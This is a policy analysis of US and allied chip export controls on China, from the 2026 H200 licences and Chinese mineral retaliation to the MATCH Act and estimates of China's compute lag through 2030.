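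Congress mostly sided with the opponents. Less than two weeks after Trump's announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The draft described in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) would require the government to notify Congress before any processor at least as capable as the H20 is sold to an adversary, much as it does with arms sales. In January, the committee approved a chip-export bill from Mast by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

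### Licences for 879,868 chips

On 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the licence records, which the government normally keeps confidential. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000 of them, and the committee named four of the buyers:

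| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 |
| **Total** | **879,868** |

The approvals covered about 26 percent of the chips requested. Some applications may still have been pending and companies may have withdrawn others, so officials did not necessarily refuse the other 74 percent. Applicants also had a reason to ask for more than they expected to get.

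All four named companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. This embarrassed an administration that had required civilian use, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after they had their licences.

A licence also doesn't prove that a sale took place. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". No official confirmed that any H200s had left for China until Kessler's hearing in July, seven months after Trump's announcement.

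Nvidia's revenue is the best clue to how many chips were delivered. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its latest quarter. Assuming a price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved. The true share could be higher, because some deliveries may fall outside that quarter and the figure excludes AMD's. Even so, the number delivered was probably well below the total that alarmed Congress.

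### Beijing limits its own purchases

Chinese officials were a large part of the reason H20 sales were so low. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised the H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. State-funded data centres reportedly had to use Chinese processors.

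Beijing treated the H200 similarly. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. Within weeks the government let a few big companies buy some. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. American licences were still available, so a lack of them does not explain the halt.

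Beijing seems to have taken seriously the American argument that buying Nvidia's chips would keep China dependent on them. It wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, even if Chinese AI companies had less computing power for a while. Beijing was therefore responsible for some of the denial of chips to Chinese companies in 2026.

That makes the licensing policy look less harmful than the approvals suggest, but the policy still does harm because it lets Beijing admit foreign chips when its own industry is short of them and block them when Huawei needs the orders. Beijing would not have that choice if a coalition refused to sell.

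### Rare earths and other minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals. Small amounts of some of them go into powerful magnets for car motors, aircraft, missiles and the positioning systems of chipmaking machines. Many countries have the ores, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting. China does most of the separation and makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets.

China began using its position in minerals soon after the allies joined the controls on chipmaking machines. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips, optics and military electronics. Later restrictions often followed an American measure within days:

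| Date | What China restricted | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence | All foreign buyers |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony, by a ban | The United States |
| February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium, by licence | All foreign buyers |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them, by licence | All foreign buyers |
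| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, by licence | All foreign buyers (suspended the next month) |

China imposed the December 2024 ban one day after the United States issued its rules on memory and foreign-made machines. The ban also forbade other countries to re-export the three metals to the United States, a type of control that China had long criticised Washington for using.

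The restrictions of April 2025 did the most damage. China imposed them in response to Trump's new tariffs, not the chip controls. Formally, they only required exporters to get licences, but officials issued licences slowly, and in May China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week. The allies had not imposed the American tariffs, but their factories ran short too. Some European suppliers stopped production lines, and Suzuki paused production of one model in Japan.

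The October rules borrowed more from American law, applying Chinese controls to foreign-made goods much as the US foreign direct product rule applies American ones. From December 2025, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other materials it had made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing would have reviewed applications case by case when the buyer meant to make or develop chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. The rules could have affected suppliers of ASML and TSMC.

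China has an advantage over the coalition because a single government controls almost the whole supply of some of these materials and doesn't have to persuade partners to stay out of the market. In the long run it faces the same problem as the West, because customers who have lost access once will pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Until those open, Beijing can make decisions faster than its opponents.

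### What Washington and The Hague conceded

Washington first responded to the magnet shortage with its own restrictions. In late May 2025 it stopped sales to China of chip-design software, some jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London, it lifted these restrictions in early July in return for faster Chinese licences for magnets. The H20 decision came less than two weeks later.

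The second concession was larger. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. This would have stopped those firms from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, one of the easiest ways around the controls. China announced its October rules ten days later. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule for a year and to cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and its ban on selling the three metals to the United States until later that month. It kept the April 2025 licensing system, so it could slow the supply of magnets again at any time.

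The Netherlands faced Chinese retaliation in the same weeks. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, fearing that the owner would move technology and production to China. Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the chips it makes in Europe. Carmakers in several countries ran low on chips worth a few cents each, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow exports again.

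The main controls of 2022–2024 on chipmaking machines stayed in place throughout. China's retaliation stopped new restrictions more effectively than it removed old ones, with AI chips as the exception. The H200 decision came less than six weeks after the truce. Trump justified it by its benefits to American jobs and taxpayers, but the timing suggests he also wanted to keep relations with Beijing calm. The year showed allies considering tighter controls that China could hurt their industries within weeks and that Washington might settle with Beijing without them.

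### What the MATCH Act would require

While the administration was licensing chip sales, members of both parties in Congress tried to force tighter controls on chipmaking machines. On 2 April 2026 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the US House of Representatives. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill.

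The bill covers chipmaking machines and their components if no rival country makes anything comparable in large numbers. This resembles the foreign availability test in American law, but counts only what rivals can make for themselves. The bill covers some equipment regardless of what rivals make, including every immersion DUV lithography machine, however precise. That would include ASML's NXT:1980i, the older model that Chinese firms turned to after the Dutch rule of 2023. It also includes machines that etch and fill the tiny channels connecting stacked chips, a step in making high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

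The controls would bar suppliers from sending the covered machines anywhere in China, even to plants that make older types of chips. They would also bar all equipment that American law can reach from going to certain Chinese facilities, including every plant that makes advanced chips, anything belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese manufacturers of chipmaking equipment. Including the equipment manufacturers matters because Chinese companies trying to replace ASML's machines still buy foreign parts. Factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's and TSMC's, would be exempt.

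A ban on servicing may matter as much as a ban on sales. A lithography machine needs regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, often from its manufacturer's engineers. The bill's definition of servicing covers repairs, training and troubleshooting by phone or online. China has bought hundreds of DUV machines since 2022, and these would keep running if only new sales were banned. Banning servicing as well would gradually make them less productive, although Chinese engineers would learn to do some of the work.

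Suppose SMIC wants another NXT:1980i on the day the bill becomes law, and the Dutch government is still willing to allow the sale. The process would go like this:

1. American diplomats immediately ask the Netherlands to ban such sales to all of China and to stop ASML from servicing machines in the listed plants.
2. Within 60 days, US officials give Congress a list of the machines and plants covered. Within 90 days, they tell it which allies have not agreed and what incentives might help.
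3. On day 150, they must either certify that every allied supplier has matched the American controls or name those that haven't. They can postpone this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking steps they can verify.
4. If they name the Netherlands, they must issue rules claiming American authority over ASML's machine and refuse permission to sell it. They would also have to refuse permission for ASML to service the machines in the listed plants.

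The United States could claim authority over an ASML machine because of a single chip inside it, as it can under the December 2024 rule. The Netherlands is exempt from that rule, but the exemption would no longer help it. Washington could instead restrict the machine's parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources for ASML's DUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could block their export for use in machines bound for China. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, a French company could make the American part that Reagan withheld, but ASML has no substitute ready for Cymer's light sources.

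Washington could lift its controls if the Netherlands later adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days if the Dutch weakened theirs. The Act would expire after five years.

### A softer version

Baumgartner prepared a revised text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the committee's meeting on 22 April. It was gentler towards the allies in several respects:

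| | Bill of 2 April | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Applications to sell covered machines | Refused | Presumed refused |
| Servicing in listed plants | Licence required, applications refused | Licence required |
| Chinese firms named or identified | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under certain US controls |

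The revised text would still cover advanced plants belonging to Huawei or Hua Hong, but not their other plants. Under a clause meant to reassure American manufacturers, nothing in the Act directs officials to impose controls on them that allies do not match in practice.

The longer deadline would give Chinese companies more public warning and more time to stockpile equipment, as they seem to have done while waiting for the allied rules of 2023. With the full extension, the allies would have 300 days under the revised bill, up from 240 under the original. The bill requires officials to certify that an extension is worth the risk and to explain how they will prevent stockpiling.

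### The case for forcing the allies to match

The sponsors argue that the United States has already made the sacrifice and that others are profiting from it. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says the bill "closes the allied gap". In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, his co-sponsors promised American and allied toolmakers a level playing field. Sales figures support the complaint. After 2022, American manufacturers sold less to blacklisted Chinese companies, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more.

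There is also a security argument. Mast said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Taken literally, this is too strong, because China already owns many of the machines and makes some equipment itself. But a country that cannot replace or maintain its best machines will find it harder to expand production.

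Fairness is a good reason to control the etching and deposition equipment that American firms and Tokyo Electron both make. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so the reason to stop its sales is security. That reason is strong because China has no good substitute for ASML's machines.

The bill would also change the payoffs in the suppliers' game by penalizing sales. Because ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American technology, the penalty would fall on them directly and might work even if their governments disagreed. The bill would not compensate the allies for lost sales or protect them from Chinese retaliation. Officials would have to tell Congress which incentives might persuade the allies, but the bill provides no money for any.

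### Objections from the allies

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026. Its foreign ministry said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December, and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned two days of talks in Washington. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that both had promised to do everything they could to stop the bill.

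The European Commission's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another. Japan has as much reason to worry, because the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

These objections are mainly about who sets the restrictions. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's sales to China, so it accepts the principle of denial. It could avoid the American rules by adopting the same ones itself, but it would still be following a foreign legislature's timetable, which is hard for any government to defend at home. CoCom's unanimity rule protected smaller members from that position.

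ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, because up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to one estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The argument is partly right, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an inferior Chinese machine. But Beijing set out to build its own industry in 2014, long before these controls, and its treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests it will favour Chinese suppliers even when foreign ones are allowed to sell. Continued sales might delay a Chinese competitor to ASML, but would also give China more machines in the meantime.

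The allies also have to consider Chinese countermeasures. In July, Beijing denounced the American plans as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has already shown that it can stop European and Japanese factories by restricting exports of Nexperia chips and magnets. Dutch and South Korean ministers could both use American law as an excuse, but this would work only if Beijing accepted it, and the minerals restrictions of 2025 hit countries that had not started the dispute.

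### The defence bill of December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Support grew in November, after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress he had shared no sensitive information. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

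Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. But the text of the defence bill that a senior House Republican published on 8 December 2026 included the Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

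Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today. The defence bill would also stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require companies to track their chips, give Congress power over advanced chip exports and require licences for remote access to AI chips. It would leave case-by-case licensing of the H200 in place. If the bill passed in that form, the Netherlands and Japan would have to stop selling China machines for making advanced chips, while the US government could still approve sales of chips such as the H200 unless Congress intervened.

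## How long denial could keep China short of computing power

How much the defence bill would change depends on how short of compute China is now and on what could end the shortage.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the centre has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

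The researchers worked mainly from satellite images. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power its computers can use. Four buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. The researchers left out a zone of nearly identical buildings that had far fewer cooling towers and probably don't hold powerful AI chips. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips could have been installed by the time each building opened. The three buildings already running would hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and 8,000 of an older model.

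Analysts compare these with American chips by converting both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) with the same peak speed. Horinger's estimate is about 81,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The unit doesn't account for software or memory, so it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in use.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. The lag is again the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With fourfold growth, this is 2.64 / 1.39, or about 1.9 years. Actual growth has been a little slower. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, which gives a lag of 2.2 years. As a check on the formula, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024,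 one of Google's, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger reached that size about two years later. The uncertainty about Horinger's chips widens the estimate to between 1.7 and 2.9 years.

### From one site to a whole country

The largest single site matters because developers train a large model on many connected chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reported that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and cited estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. But one site is a poor measure of a country's total computing power, since Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent more abroad.

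National estimates show a smaller gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, put American installed compute at about six times all the compute available to Chinese firms. Epoch AI attributes 72 percent of the compute installed since 2022 to the United States and 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of an American group's visits to 14 AI and robotics laboratories, gives a ratio of eight.

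If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a six- to eightfold gap puts China 18 to 21 months behind. Huxiu estimates the lag at two to three years. The difference may come from how China uses its chips. Huxiu reports that more than half of China's computing power is used to run models for customers, so it cannot be used to train new ones.

These lags stay constant only if both sides grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year. If the world record kept growing 3.3 times a year, the ratio would rise from 14 to about 36 by then, and the lag from 2.2 years to three. At its projected rate, Horinger would need six and a half years to reach Colossus 2's current size.

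The national figures may diverge too. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Chinese capacity would grow from 1,037 to 2,782 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) between the end of 2025 and 2028, multiplying by about 1.4 each year. The forecast appears to cover only computers in China, so it would miss those that Chinese firms rent elsewhere.

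Growth in American computing power will probably slow as well. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, a factor of 2.1 each year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, a sixfold American lead would put China 2.4 years behind instead of 1.5.

### Huawei's processors

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output amounts to only 880,000 H100-equivalents.

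Because SMIC has no EUV machines, its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is another limit. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. If half of all 665-square-millimetre pieces worked, about 66 percent of 400-square-millimetre pieces from the same line would. In 2026 Huawei moved from the 910C, which has two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, to its successor, the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400. Huawei probably accepted less silicon per chip to get more working chips from SMIC.

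Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC rather than SMIC, and a teardown also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Horinger is full of 910Cs, so its size partly reflects the chips Huawei obtained from Taiwan and South Korea before the controls tightened. China could not yet fill such a site with the same chips from its own factories.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tightest limit in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 ban, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, half will use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

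The Chinese memory maker CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to start 100,000 a month in 2028. Yet with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

More memory helps Huawei so little because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, so it has nearly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should fall to 11 times, but its chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so it will still have about 100 times as much computing power.

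Huawei does somewhat better on the speed at which its chips move data, which often matters more for running models than for training them. By that measure, Huawei's output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, a huge increase but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

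### Machines already in China, and Chinese replacements

China already has hundreds of DUV lithography machines, but they can produce far fewer advanced wafers than simple ones, because a layer that needs four passes occupies a machine about four times as long as a layer that needs one.

The value of a servicing ban depends on how quickly the fleet would deteriorate without its manufacturers' engineers, which is uncertain. If output fell by 15 percent a year, it would halve in a little over four years, which would be a serious constraint by 2030. If Chinese technicians could hold the loss to 5 percent a year, output would take more than 13 years to halve, and new machines could easily replace the lost output.

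New machines matter more for memory, where China needs rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold by 2030, partly by tripling its total output of working memory and partly by raising HBM's share of that output from 9 percent to more than 30 percent. A ban on lithography machines would mainly slow the growth in total output. Converting existing production lines to HBM requires other equipment, which the MATCH Act also covers.

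China is also trying to build its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI thinks it probably won't succeed until after 2030. Huawei plans to get around the lack of these machines by stacking layers of processor circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one on a much denser process.

### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

Foreign chips could add to China's compute much sooner. The H200 contains the same processor as the H100, according to the think tank IFP, so each one counts as about one H100-equivalent. AMD's MI325X, a chip of the same class, counts as about 1.3, based on AMD's specifications. If companies delivered all 879,868 chips that Washington had licensed by May 2026, China would gain between 880,000 and 1.15 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of the two chips, which is at least as much as Huawei's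 whole output for the year. If they delivered only a tenth, as Nvidia's revenue suggests, the gain would be about the size of Horinger.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s, somewhat fewer than companies had applied to send, would give China more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei are consistent with that.

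Smuggling has probably brought more computing power into China than licensed exports have. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the server use about 1.4 kilowatts, that is equivalent to over a million H100s. Newer chips would deliver more computing for the same power.

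Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. Many ordinary servers take the same route, but servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips. The article finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the total would match the computing power of about 550,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, and the conversion is rough, but the prices are hard to explain without a large illegal trade.

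Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put that capacity at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
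|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026, with all kinds of memory | 880,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2028, with only Chinese HBM | about 1 million |
| Licensed H200 and MI325X chips, if all delivered | 880,000–1.15 million |
| Smuggled servers visible in 2026 trade data | about 550,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad by the end of 2027 | 2.8 million |
| For comparison, Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

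These rows can't be added together, because some are a year's production and others are capacity in use, but they show that foreign chips rival or exceed everything Huawei makes. Over the next two years, Washington can therefore do more to keep China short of computing power by closing these routes than the Netherlands and Japan can by withholding chipmaking machines.

On 19 November 2026, Washington began to close one gap in its controls, Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A new rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply these chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies.

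Early signs suggest the rule has some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its computing power abroad. Asian data centres were looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. But the rule was only weeks old, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

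### Whether denial speeds up Chinese substitution

Jensen Huang and other critics of the controls argue that tightening them pushes China towards self-reliance and wastes a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Huxiu compares Chinese laboratories with Toyota, which had few resources, learned to build better cars for less and eventually overtook Detroit's carmakers.

On the other side, the AI developer Anthropic argues that democracies already have the advantage and mostly need to avoid giving it away. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, credits American and allied controls with much of the growing gap between Chinese and American chips. Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so both have a commercial interest in the policy.

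Both sides largely agree that Beijing wants its own chip industry, and its limits on purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips suggest that selling to China won't keep it dependent. Critics of export controls have a stronger argument about Chinese companies, which had little reason to try Huawei's chips while they could get Nvidia's. Controls push these companies to Huawei, and each difficult job they run exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could plausibly catch up this way, but that the process has only begun.

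DeepSeek's experience shows that switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips is difficult. It tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that most of DeepSeek's output still ran on Western hardware.

China is furthest behind in EUV lithography, where ASML has never been allowed to sell it a machine. It has moved faster in processors and memory, where its factories could still buy much of their equipment abroad. If being cut off were the main reason China develops substitutes, it should have made the most progress in EUV. The comparison is imperfect because EUV is also the hardest step to copy, but it suggests that denying chips and denying machines have different effects. Huawei gains customers when China can't import chips, but its suppliers struggle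 to serve them when they can't import machines.

Banning chips while still selling chipmaking machines is therefore the combination most likely to help a Chinese rival, and it is roughly what the coalition did in 2023 and 2024. The defence bill leans the other way, with tighter limits on machines and continued licensing of older chips. This should hold back Chinese production more, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that H200s help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute in the short term.

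### Why China learns faster than the Soviet Union did

The Soviet record would be a misleading guide to how long denial could work against China. Soviet engineers got little out of the memory plant they bought from Japan, whereas by August 2023 SMIC was using imported DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips good enough for a Huawei phone. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, the phone stunned analysts even though yields were reportedly low.

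Chinese firms have stronger reasons to use new technology than Soviet managers with production quotas did, because Huawei has to compete with Cambricon, Alibaba and others for customers and for CXMT's memory. Chinese factories also get more practice than Soviet chipmakers did, since Huawei already makes a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia.

Knowledge also spreads more easily in China than it did under Soviet secrecy. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek developed a technique to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and that the technique was in general use across the Chinese industry within a year.

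Wilse-Samson stresses another difference, that the Soviet Union had a largely separate industrial system, while Chinese supply chains are closely entangled with American industry. Chinese engineers learned on the same machines as their competitors. This makes them better at absorbing technology but leaves their factories more exposed if parts and servicing stop. China will probably recover from a given restriction faster than the Soviet Union would have, provided it can still get the equipment it needs.

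### Three scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group estimated how large the compute gap would be in 2030 under two American policies. With strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling, controls rented compute and withdraws the H200 licences. With a more transactional approach, it lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. The results also depend on how quickly China expands its own production:

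| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Washington sets the policy on chips, but how fast China can produce its own depends partly on whether the Netherlands and Japan withhold chipmaking machines. The table is therefore a rough guide to what the coalition achieves. If it succeeds in withholding only chips or only machines, the gap is about five, which is smaller than today's.

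Under strict enforcement, a five-to-one American lead in computing power output looks too small. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much computing power as Huawei in 2030, even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028. Including other designers in both countries would change that ratio somewhat, but the American lead would shrink to five to one only if American output stalled.

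The lags below use growth of 3.3 times a year for the low end of each range and 2.1 for the high end.

| Coordination | What happens | Compute gap in 2030 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | The allies withhold machines and servicing, and Washington closes the routes for foreign chips | 12–17 to 1 | 2.1–3.8 years |
| Partial | Either machines or foreign chips still reach China in quantity | 5–8 to 1 | 1.3–2.8 years |
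| Failed | Both do | 2–3 to 1 | 0.6–1.5 years |

The gap of 12 under tight coordination is Rhodium Group's forecast for 2027 under strict enforcement. Using that figure assumes that China stops the gap from widening further. The gap of 8 under partial coordination is the highest of the current national estimates. No forecast supports the gap of 2 under failed coordination, which is a guess at how far free trade could narrow the difference.

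Some gap would probably remain even then, because Chinese laboratories are short of money as well as chips. In testimony to Congress, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Export controls therefore do not explain all of the present lag, although Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips.

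Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two policies it considers, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either. China's lag in 2030 would then be between one and three years. The tight scenario could last longer, but it depends on a few machines that China is working to replace. If China began mass-producing lithography machines good enough for advanced chips soon after 2030, the lag would start to shrink once factories had installed enough of them.

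## How long a lead in AI models would last

China has between a sixth and an eighth as much computing power as the United States, which puts it 18 to 21 months behind, but its models trail by less. Epoch AI found that since 2023 they have been seven months behind the best American models on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The length of a lead can mean how long American developers are alone at each new level of capability or how long they stay ahead overall. They have had each new level to themselves for 4 to 14 months, but they have stayed ahead since at least 2023 because they had advanced further by the time Chinese developers reached each level. A government that wants time to prepare for a dangerous new capability should use the first measure, while one that wants its companies and armed forces to have better models than China's every year should use the second.

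### Why models spread faster than chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by these efficiency gains.

Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity has, and assume for illustration that new methods triple efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows 9.9-fold a year. A rival with a sixth of the compute that learned every new method immediately would be log 6 / log 9.9 years behind, or about nine months, instead of the 18 months it would be if only compute grew. If each method reached it six months late, it would be about a year behind.

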